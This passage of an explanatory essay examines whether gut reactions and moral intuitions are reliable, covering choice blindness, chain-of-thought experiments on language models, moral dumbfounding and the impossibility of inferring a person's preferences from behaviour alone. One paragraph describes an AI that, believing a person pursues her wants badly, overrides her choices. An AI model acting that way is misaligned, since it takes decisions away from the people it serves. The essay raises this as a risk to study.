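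Being able to justify a reaction is also weak evidence that it has a good basis. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, and people gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to choose the pair on the far right, and praised its quality. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) points out that the pair on the right may really have looked brighter to some of these shoppers, in which case they correctly reported why they chose it but were mistaken about the stockings.

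### Does the unconscious mind choose better?

Some people take the jam study to show that the unconscious mind is better than conscious thought at making complicated decisions. This claim is much stronger than the claim that giving reasons can distort a preference. Its best-known defender is the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis. His unconscious thought theory holds that the mind keeps weighing a problem while attention is elsewhere, and that it can handle more facts this way.

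In a 2006 experiment, Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people information about four cars and asked them to choose the best. Scientific American's *Can We Rely on Our Intuition?* reports that when each car had four attributes, people who spent four minutes thinking chose better than people who spent the time on puzzles. When each car had 12 attributes, 60% of the puzzle group chose the best car, compared with only 25% of the thinkers, which is no better than guessing.

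The experiment made conscious thought unusually difficult because the facts appeared one at a time in random order, and people could not look back at them. The researchers also decided which car was best, and researchers in many such experiments gave trivial features such as cupholders the same weight as fuel economy. Later researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them and found that most had chosen the car that best fitted their own priorities, whether they had thought about it, been distracted or answered at once.

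Many researchers then failed to replicate the advantage of distraction. Newell and Shanks reviewed the field in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and found little evidence that conscious thought leads to worse choices in complex situations. A later Dutch experiment with almost 400 people varied the difficulty of the distraction, the time available and the complexity of the decision. Distraction gave no advantage, and about 60% chose the best option on average. The same team pooled earlier experiments and found that the evidence for the theory came from fairly small ones.

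Distraction may still change what people give weight to. In *Differential impact of affective and cognitive attributes on preference* (2015), 60 people who had been distracted rated a flat with emotionally appealing features 6.30 on average and a flat with more practical strengths 5.43. Neither flat was objectively better, so this isn't evidence that distraction improves choices.

The failure of unconscious thought theory does not undermine the poster study. Its result can be explained without unconscious problem-solving if the women's first impressions were a good guide to what they would enjoy and the task made them rely on those impressions less.

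### Language models that reason before answering

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether language models have trouble with the same tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They chose six kinds of task on which verbal thinking makes people do worse, and tested models with and without it. Some of the results were:

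| Task | Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Recognising a face among similar ones | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions (rounds needed, fewer is better) | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
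| Spotting a contradiction | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Choosing the best of four flats, when one is clearly best | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 95% |

The third task is the closest parallel to the posters. A model saw the same ten vehicles repeatedly and had to learn which of two labels each one had. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o soon got all ten right when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it was still getting only about eight right after 15 rounds, the score it would get by relying on that one feature. Telling the models firmly to match the licence plates removed the disadvantage of reasoning. Reasoning seems to have led them to a rule that was easy to state but wrong for two of the vehicles.

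Reasoning helped with the flats because the models, unlike Dijksterhuis's participants, could look back at every fact. It also helped several models spot contradictions, probably because they had learned a lot of formal logic. It made no clear difference to a task about tilting cups of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is likely to cause trouble when the difficulty comes from putting the material into words, and less likely when it comes from the limits of human memory.

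*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found in 2026 experiments that too much reasoning did the most harm on the hardest test, which asked what characters believe about each other's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% accuracy at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on two easier tests of social understanding. Reasoning models beat comparable models without reasoning in every comparison on one of these tests and lost every comparison on the other. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a 2026 finding that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable.

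### Moral dumbfounding

Later satisfaction gives some check on a taste. Moral reactions have no such obvious check, and people often can't justify them either.

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 30 students about several stories, in a study that circulated widely but never appeared in a journal. In the most famous story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. The interviewer argued against each of their reasons, for instance by pointing out the contraception when a student mentioned birth defects. Many students gave up one reason after another without changing their minds, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

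Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and then use reasoning to defend them, much as a lawyer defends a client.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the students probably did have reasons. When they asked people directly, many did not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others held that incest is wrong whatever its consequences. This is a reason too, even if the person can't derive it from anything more basic, since every justification has to stop somewhere. Once the researchers set aside everyone who held either view, hardly anyone left fitted the definition of dumbfounded.

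Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that one's judgement rests on it. They looked for people who mentioned harm without prompting, agreed that it was a reason when asked, and applied the same principle to other cases. Few people did all of this, and many of the others admitted that they had no reason for their judgement. The objection is a good one, because people can give reasons that did not produce their choices, as the people with the switched photographs did. But the standard is high, since most people would have trouble stating a consistent principle even behind moral judgements that nobody disputes.

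People who condemn Julie and Mark may also be responding to the risk to the pair's relationship or family, which the story makes easy to miss. The philosopher Peter Railton illustrates this with a version in which Julie and Mark play Russian roulette for fun, nobody gets hurt, and they feel closer afterwards. Most people would still say they did wrong, because of the risk they took.

### The case against automatic moral reactions

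The philosophers Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Joshua Greene, in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), argue that automatic moral reactions deserve little trust in some situations, even when they are strong and widely shared. Greene, who is also a psychologist, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings for common scenes and a manual mode for unusual ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

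1. An automatic reaction can be reliable only if trial and error has shaped it, through evolution, culture or the person's own experience.
2. Some moral problems, such as climate change or choices about new medical technologies, are too new for this to have happened.
3. If automatic reactions were reliable about these problems, it would therefore be a matter of luck.
4. Deliberate reasoning can deal with new problems, because it works from general principles and the facts of the case.
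5. So on unfamiliar problems we should rely less on automatic reactions and more on deliberate reasoning.

The first premise is close to Kahneman and Klein's view that an expert's hunch is reliable only if the situation offers valid cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them. Greene adds that if people who agree on the facts still disagree about a moral problem, the problem is probably unfamiliar in his sense.

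Singer and Greene also argue from cases in which a reaction seems to respond to the wrong thing. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In one of Greene's studies, 31% of participants approved of pushing him, while 63% approved of using a switch to drop him onto the track through a trapdoor. Singer suggests that our ancestors evolved an aversion to killing with their hands because that was how people killed each other for most of human history. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing is ancient or modern.

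Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the key step is the claim that pushing someone and pressing a switch are morally alike. That claim is itself a moral intuition, and no experiment supports it. Greene can answer that experiments are still useful, because few people know that physical contact affects their judgement, and most would reject its influence if they did. That seems right about contact, but the fourth premise still has a problem. Someone who reasons that one death is better than five starts from the intuition that numbers matter, and evolution presumably shaped that intuition too. Singer regards it as a rational insight rather than a product of evolution, but a defender of the other intuitions could say the same about them.

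### Moral intuition as something learned

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Railton replies that automatic reactions need not be crude. In his view, the brain's emotional systems constantly learn from experience what is likely to be dangerous, rewarding or hurtful, and adjust as the evidence changes. A tactful person senses that a joke would be unkind well before she could explain why. Railton calls this kind of well-trained sensitivity "attunement". Both attunement and reasoned belief can go wrong when the experience behind them is narrow or misleading.

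Railton informally tested Singer and Greene's account on his students with a version of the trolley problem in which you beckon to a man, who steps onto the track and dies, stopping the trolley. Most students disapproved, even though beckoning requires no physical force. Railton suggests that they were responding to what sort of person would do this and whether one could trust him. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people put more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for several, and hand them more money in economic games. This supports Railton's account of what the students were reacting to, although it doesn't show that people who refuse are more trustworthy.

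Fiery Cushman, in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), and Crockett, in *Models of Morality* (2013), explain in more detail how a moral reaction could be learned. They borrow from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment, a distinction between two ways of evaluating an action. A model-based system works out what the action would lead to in this case. A model-free system just looks up a value that it has attached to the action in the past, and updates it after each outcome:

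new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a child starts with no feeling about pushing people, so the value of pushing is 0. She pushes someone three times, and each push ends in tears and a scolding, scored as −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls to −2, then −3.6, then about −4.9. Years later someone describes a case in which a push would save five lives. Her model-based system can take the five lives into account, but her model-free system still returns −4.9, and pushing feels wrong.

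Habits in animals work in a similar way. In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats that had pressed a lever hundreds of times for sugar kept pressing it even after he had taught them to associate the sugar with illness. Rats with less practice pressed less. In a study by Cushman and colleagues, people pretended to do violent things, such as hitting a man's fake leg with a hammer. They knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things. Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian system, which makes people approach or withdraw from some things without first learning that a particular action has good results.

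This theory could explain real cases of dumbfounding, because a person can store a learned value without storing the outcomes that produced it, and so cannot recover the evidence. It also suggests when to trust such a reaction. A value learned from many pushes summarizes well what usually happens when people push each other, so it is useful to someone tempted to push in an argument. It contains no information about what is different on the footbridge. Greene could accept all of this, and Railton could answer that intuition also draws on the model-based system, so it can respond to what is unusual about a case. Both are probably right about some reactions. The formula also does not account for whether the scoldings were fair. A child whose parents scolded her for playing with children of another religion could learn in the same way to feel that it was wrong.

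### Repugnance

The dispute became political after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), the physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued for banning human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He asked whether anyone could give a fully adequate argument for the horror of incest or of eating human flesh. He thought that people who feel no such horror have lost something, and that we should be suspicious of anyone who can explain it away. Kass also gave arguments against cloning, including the risks to the child and the pressure to live up to the person copied, but he thought the repugnance captured something these arguments did not.

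The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied to Kass and others in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argues that disgust is mainly about contamination and expresses a wish not to be reminded that we are animals and will die. Anger, by contrast, usually involves the thought that someone has done wrong or caused harm, a claim that other people can examine and dispute. Throughout history, people in power have projected disgust onto groups such as Jews, women, gay people and India's lowest castes, and treated the feeling as proof that these groups were contaminating. Nussbaum accepts that the law can protect people from a neighbour's sewage, which really is disgusting and often dangerous, but she rejects disgust as a reason to ban what harms nobody.

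The historical record better supports Nussbaum. It shows that repugnance can be just as strong when it has no good basis, so its strength is poor evidence. This does not make all repugnance baseless, since most people also feel it at torture. Nussbaum also raises a point that has little to do with accuracy. The flat-hunter does not owe anyone a justification for disliking dim rooms, because she is the one who would live in them. But a law against cloning, or a refusal to deal with an agent because of his accent, affects other people, and they are entitled to ask for a reason they could in principle accept.

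### What could show that a moral reaction is right?

Much of this disagreement depends on what a moral reaction would be accurate about. If it is a prediction of harm, people can check it as they would a doctor's hunch. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so anyone who felt in 1997 that cloning a child would be dangerous was right, and could point to the evidence. Railton's argument is strongest for reactions like this. But Kass thought cloning would be wrong even if it were perfectly safe, and no medical trial could confirm or refute that.

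If a reaction is about what is right or wrong, we can check it only against other moral judgements. Singer puts more trust in general principles, such as that suffering is bad whoever suffers, and would give up reactions to particular cases that conflict with them. Kass trusts some reactions to cases more than any principle. The philosopher John Rawls recommended adjusting principles and reactions until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. This is reasonable, but two careful people who start with different convictions may still disagree afterwards.

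Some faults in a reaction can be detected without knowing the right answer, just as someone behind the targets in Kahneman's shooting arcade can see how widely a team's shots scatter. Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which people read trolley problems affected their judgements, and that it affected professional philosophers about as much as anyone else. Researchers can also look for causes the person would disown, as Greene did with physical contact. These checks can give reason to distrust a reaction, but a reaction that passes them may still be wrong. When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriage between black and white people, only 4% approved. The disapproval was steady, and many people would have defended it after long reflection.

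## Why can an AI not separate signal from bias by watching behaviour alone?

People can check a moral reaction against their other judgements, but an AI that only watches someone's behaviour has only that person's choices to go on. To work out what the person wants, it has to assume something about how wants lead to choices.

### The standard choice model

Most systems assume that people usually choose what they like best but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference between the options is large. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward):

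P(option) = exp(β × its reward) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Machine-learning researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. The number β (beta) measures how closely choices follow rewards. Suppose someone values one flat a point more than another. She will choose the better flat 50% of the time if β is 0, 73% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 3. As β grows further, she almost never picks the worse one.

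*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their interpretation, the person always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the observer can't see, so her choices only look random. This suits many gut reactions. An apparent slip could be her response to a smell of damp. Both interpretations predict the same choices, so the choices can't show which is right.

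The formula often works well. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula's version for two options, is standard in training language models on people's choices. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), this model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice, when usually only a few mattered.

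The model goes wrong when errors are systematic. Suppose the flat-hunter is viewing flats that she would be exactly as happy to accept as to refuse. The model expects her to refuse half of them, but rain puts her in a bad mood, and on rainy days she refuses 90%. With two options, the formula gives

β × (reward for refusing − reward for accepting) = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If β is 1, the AI infers that refusing is worth 2.2 points more to her than accepting, when the true difference is zero. If it has also inferred that every extra £100 of rent lowers a flat's value to her by half a point, it will treat these flats as if they were about £440 a month more expensive. Watching more rainy viewings only makes it more certain of this. A β of 2 halves the gap to 1.1, but no value of β removes it. The AI could add the weather to its model, but it would still have to decide whether she wants to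 refuse flats in the rain or is making a mistake.

Even when the formula is right, choices don't fully determine rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that larger rewards with proportionally more noise produce the same choices. It also warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of a person's beliefs and constraints if the model leaves them out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity in choices that unfold over time. An AI could add a bonus to a person's inferred reward for entering a situation and subtract it when she leaves, without changing her best course of action. The scale and bonus ambiguities are fairly harmless because they don't change what is best for her in the setting where the AI observed her.

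### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI can infer if it assumes nothing about how rational a person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what she wants into what she does, so it includes all her skill and all her biases. The result is her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

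p(R) = π

They then assume the AI already knows her whole policy, π. It can predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. The only task left is to split π into p and R, which is like trying to find two numbers from their sum alone.

Every reward function fits the observed behaviour π, because any reward R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Three "degenerate" pairs also fit any behaviour but tell us nothing useful about the person. For every sensible pair, there is another that produces the same behaviour with both the reward and the planner reversed.

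Suppose the flat-hunter accepts any decent flat unless the agent has a certain accent. These explanations all fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore her wants | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the most rewarding action | Copy her, prejudice included |
| Not to do what she does | Always takes the least rewarding action | The opposite of what she would do |
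| A good home | Sensibly, apart from a prejudice against the accent | Show her the flat with a different agent |
| A bad home | As the woman in the row above would if her wants were reversed | Find her the worst flat |

The first three rows are the degenerate pairs, the fourth is the sensible explanation, and the fifth is its reverse. All five correctly predict what she will do at every viewing. The AI could send a different agent and discover that the accent causes her refusals, but that fact is already part of her policy. It doesn't show whether she would endorse her dislike of the accent, as she would her dislike of dim rooms, or reject it.

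An AI that guesses wrong could do a lot of harm. Regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward that the AI's actions bring her. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

For example, suppose the AI must accept or refuse a flat for her, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it accepts when accepting is worth −1 and refusing is worth 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. It can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other policy can guarantee less.

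### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here:

1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can generate the behaviour by running one on the other. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
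2. A programmer can build each degenerate pair from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, so these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.
4. The sensible pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones. It must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

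The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture with weak support. A sensible account of a person could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate a long record of events. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for such an account for thousands of years without success, but this only shows that it is hard to find.

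The third step is a problem even if the fourth is wrong. Suppose the AI considers an explanation half as likely for every extra bit of code it needs, and the two minus signs take two bits. It will favour the sensible pair over its reverse by four to one. Both pairs fit everything she does equally well, so watching her longer cannot change those odds, and the AI will always see a serious chance that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

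Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures, such as a pair that uses the first explanation in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't get these from observing behaviour, however much it observes. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Some normative assumptions are hardly controversial, such as that people don't consistently pursue the opposite of what they want. But to advise the flat-hunter, an AI also needs an assumption such as that refusing a flat because of an accent is an error, while refusing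 one because it is dim is not.

These assumptions also affect how much control the AI takes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an AI serves someone's preferences but believes she pursues them badly, it will expect to serve them better by overriding her. If it has mistaken a preference for a bias, it will override choices that were right.

### Beliefs are a third unknown

People's actions also depend on their beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may trust the odds and want to win money, or she may take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has the tens and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, yet she acts rationally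 in both.

A weaker belief combined with a stronger want can also produce the same behaviour. If the flat-hunter is worried about damp, the strength of her reluctance depends roughly on how likely she thinks damp is, multiplied by how much she would mind it. A gap of 2.2 points could mean that she sees an 11% chance of damp and would mark the flat down 20 points for it, or that she sees a 55% chance and would mark it down 4. In the first case she needs a survey before she signs anything, while in the second she might accept some damp for a lower rent.

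Observing behaviour can at least narrow down what someone believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that has a known goal and makes the best choices its beliefs allow. In one example, a medical AI has correctly learned the effects of two treatments, but nobody has observed it with patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two sets of beliefs would explain everything it has done so far but lead it to choose different treatments for these patients. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer knows only that the difference in expected benefit between the two treatments, as the AI sees it, lies between −1 and 1. The behaviour narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the range still includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI would prefer.

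### What an AI can infer with assumptions

Researchers have tried several sets of assumptions. Evans and colleagues, who built the simulated town with the doughnut shop, infer what a person wants, what she believes and how easily she gives in to temptation all at once. They model temptation with a formula that shrinks a reward *d* days away:

value now = reward ÷ (1 + d)

Under this formula, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by a month, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, and she prefers to wait for the $110. When the month is up, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

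Their system considers people who are never tempted, people who don't foresee their own temptation and people who do. Someone who doesn't foresee it sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and goes in. Someone who foresees it takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The system also allows for false beliefs. If the longer route leads past a noodle shop that is closed, the person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

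Evans and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only a few kinds of people. Everyone in their model tries to get what they want, even if they do it badly, so nobody pursues the opposite. Their own result therefore depends on whether real people resemble these kinds.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid making such a list by training a neural network to imitate the planner. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the AI knows what she wants in some of the tasks, or that her planning is close to optimal, in which case they first trained the network to plan optimally. They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around a grid, most of them with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence:

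| What the AI assumes | Share of the possible reward it obtains (average of all 12) | Moves it predicts correctly (for a person with no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some wants known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, trained to be optimal first | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

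The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The version of the network with neither assumption predicted people's moves best, but its inferences about what they wanted were almost useless. Predicting someone's choices well is therefore poor evidence that an AI has correctly inferred what they want.

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. For a person with no bias, an exact planning method obtained 98.1% of the possible reward, and the learned planners obtained about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine learning with what psychologists know about biases.

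A known bias can help an AI learn what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including noise, optimism and short-sightedness. If the AI knew the type and strength of the departure, seven of the eight could reveal more about what a person wanted than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged into traffic in much the same way whatever his preferences, so the AI learned almost nothing about which of four sets of preferences he had. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally. Watching short-sighted drivers removed about half of the AI's uncertainty about their preferences.

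Suppose, similarly, that the flat-hunter would accept either of two flats on a dry day, so her choices don't show which she prefers. If the AI knows that rain takes two points off her impression of any flat, and she accepts the first in the rain but refuses the second, it can infer that she likes the first more. If it doesn't know about the rain, it may wrongly conclude that she wouldn't be happy in the second.

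Chan and colleagues also found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. But the AI often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. This is encouraging, because a designer is more likely to know that rain lowers someone's ratings than to know exactly how much. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the wants and the biases.

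### Recent work

Later studies use more realistic settings but still rely on assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a method for detecting what a driver tends to overlook. It worked in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were simulated, and the researchers gave the system the drivers' goals. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing tasks that best reveal the limits of someone's planning.

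A person may also still be discovering what she likes, as the flat-hunter probably is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an AI assumes only that someone's choices become nearly optimal over time, it can generally infer her favourite option in each situation but not how she ranks the others. The AI can infer more under the Boltzmann model, but that model assumes she already knows exactly how much each option is worth to her.

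In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models, whose decision-making they had not programmed. The models played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. The researchers used the models' moves to estimate how much weight each gave to these goals, along with five ways its decisions could fall short, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating its last move. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Estimates from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently help predict choices in the games.

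Success in a second game is better evidence than a good fit in the first, because the estimates are then less likely to describe only quirks of one game. But it can't rule out a reversed pair, which would predict the second game just as well. Abels and colleagues had another check, because they had instructed the models to play 24 characters with different priorities. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, with some differences between models and games. This check isn't possible with a human flat-hunter, because nobody can assign her priorities.

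### How far the impossibility result reaches

The impossibility result shows that behaviour alone can't rule out absurd explanations, but it doesn't show that an AI with ordinary assumptions will usually go wrong. The Google Maps project assumed that drivers mostly choose routes they like, which was close enough to the truth to be useful. Assumptions matter more for gut reactions, because a preference and a prejudice can lead to the same refusal and both explanations are plausible.

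People also routinely judge each other's wants and errors, and they often agree. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, 120 people rated explanations for someone's route through the simulated town. His earlier trips suggested that he preferred the vegetarian café, and when he ended up at the doughnut shop, participants rated temptation the most plausible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann think such agreement shows that people share normative assumptions, since behaviour alone could not have led them to the same conclusions.

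But this agreement has limits. When 50 people saw two trips to the doughnut shop and one to the café, only 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Evans and colleagues take this as support for their system, which had favoured the café by a similarly small margin, but people were split almost evenly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

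An AI could learn what people agree on by reading what they say about one another's mistakes. What people say is also behaviour, so a strange enough planner could explain that too. But the AI would need only one main assumption, that people are mostly right when they agree that something is an error. This is much easier to defend than a separate assumption about every bias, and it seems the most promising way around the impossibility result. The assumption fails when people share a prejudice. An AI that learned in 1958 which reactions Americans regarded as mistakes would not have counted disapproval of marriage between black and white people as one.

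### Do language models have the missing assumptions?

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people say about each other's mistakes, so they may already have picked up the shared assumptions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models predict people will choose more rationally than they do, a mistake people also make about each other. When the models inferred what someone wanted from his choices, their conclusions closely matched those of human judges. Models do seem to share people's way of interpreting behaviour, including the tendency to find a good reason for a choice that had none. A model and a person might therefore both mistake the flat-hunter's refusals on rainy days for a real preference.

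Telling a model that something is a bias also doesn't ensure that the model will discount it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told two models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred the larger amount, which was always in Tenits (for example, 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, or 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas). Anyone would take the larger amount, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better, but the models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. In other experiments, the models were given research summaries that described loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as a bias. The more loss aversion a summary reported, the more the models themselves showed.

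Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiments also tested the models' own choices, not their conclusions about a person they were advising. Still, the currency experiment is a reason to doubt that a language model will recognise which choices reflect what a person wants.

A language model can probably tell that most people would call it prejudice to refuse a flat because of the agent's accent, and a matter of taste to refuse one because it is dim. But if a flat-hunter refuses a dim flat shown by an agent with that accent, the model can't tell from her refusal whether she was reacting to the accent or the light.

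## What further evidence could an AI use to separate them?

If the flat-hunter refuses a dim flat shown by an agent with a certain accent, an AI can examine the circumstances in which she chose, ask her questions, time her answers, or find out what experience shaped her reactions. The impossibility result still applies, so the AI needs assumptions to interpret this evidence too, but some of them are fairly safe.

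### The circumstances of a choice

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues describe the AI's task as an inversion problem. The AI has data on what people do, but its designers care about what people want or know, and have to infer that from the behaviour. The researchers compare this to sonar, which records only how long a sound takes to come back. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that returns after two seconds comes from something about 1,500 metres away. But the exact speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, and a navigator who gets these wrong will misjudge the distance. Recording more echoes won't correct the error.

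The main example is an imaginary Doritos lover who keeps only small bags in the house. She buys a "smart pantry" that observes what she eats and orders more of it. She never runs out of milk, but the pantry gradually replaces the small bags with many large ones, because she eats whatever is there. The pantry accurately predicts what she will eat, but she ends up eating more than she wants to.

They suggest comparing behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end, so if people often click on a certain kind of post but rarely finish it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. They also suggest surveying a small group and applying the results to similar people. A survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes regret it much less.

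Designers can also record the circumstances in which people make judgments. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical algorithm that accounted for radiologists' tiredness, and most did not even record how long the radiologist had been working. This approach has been more successful with search engines, where people tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking people's eyes, and engineers used the measurements to improve the rankings.

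That correction was easy to justify because nobody wants a web page for its position in a list. Correcting for rain is harder to justify because rain can bring out a real smell of damp as well as lower the flat-hunter's mood. Discounting every refusal on a wet day would therefore discard some good warnings.

Always trusting the slower behaviour would also be a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, but they concede that automatic responses can be better, sometimes substantially, when the environment is fairly predictable and people have had practice. Even the most thoughtful behaviour in the data may be somewhat biased, so giving it more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

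### Two-system models

Some researchers build the distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking into the AI's model of a person. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives each person two reward functions. His example is someone on a diet who is choosing a snack:

| | Doughnut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reward (System 1) | 1 | 0 |
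| Deliberate reward (System 2) | −1 | 1 |

The person chooses the option with the highest value, after subtracting the effort of resisting temptation:

value = deliberate reward − ψ × (highest automatic reward available − automatic reward of this option)

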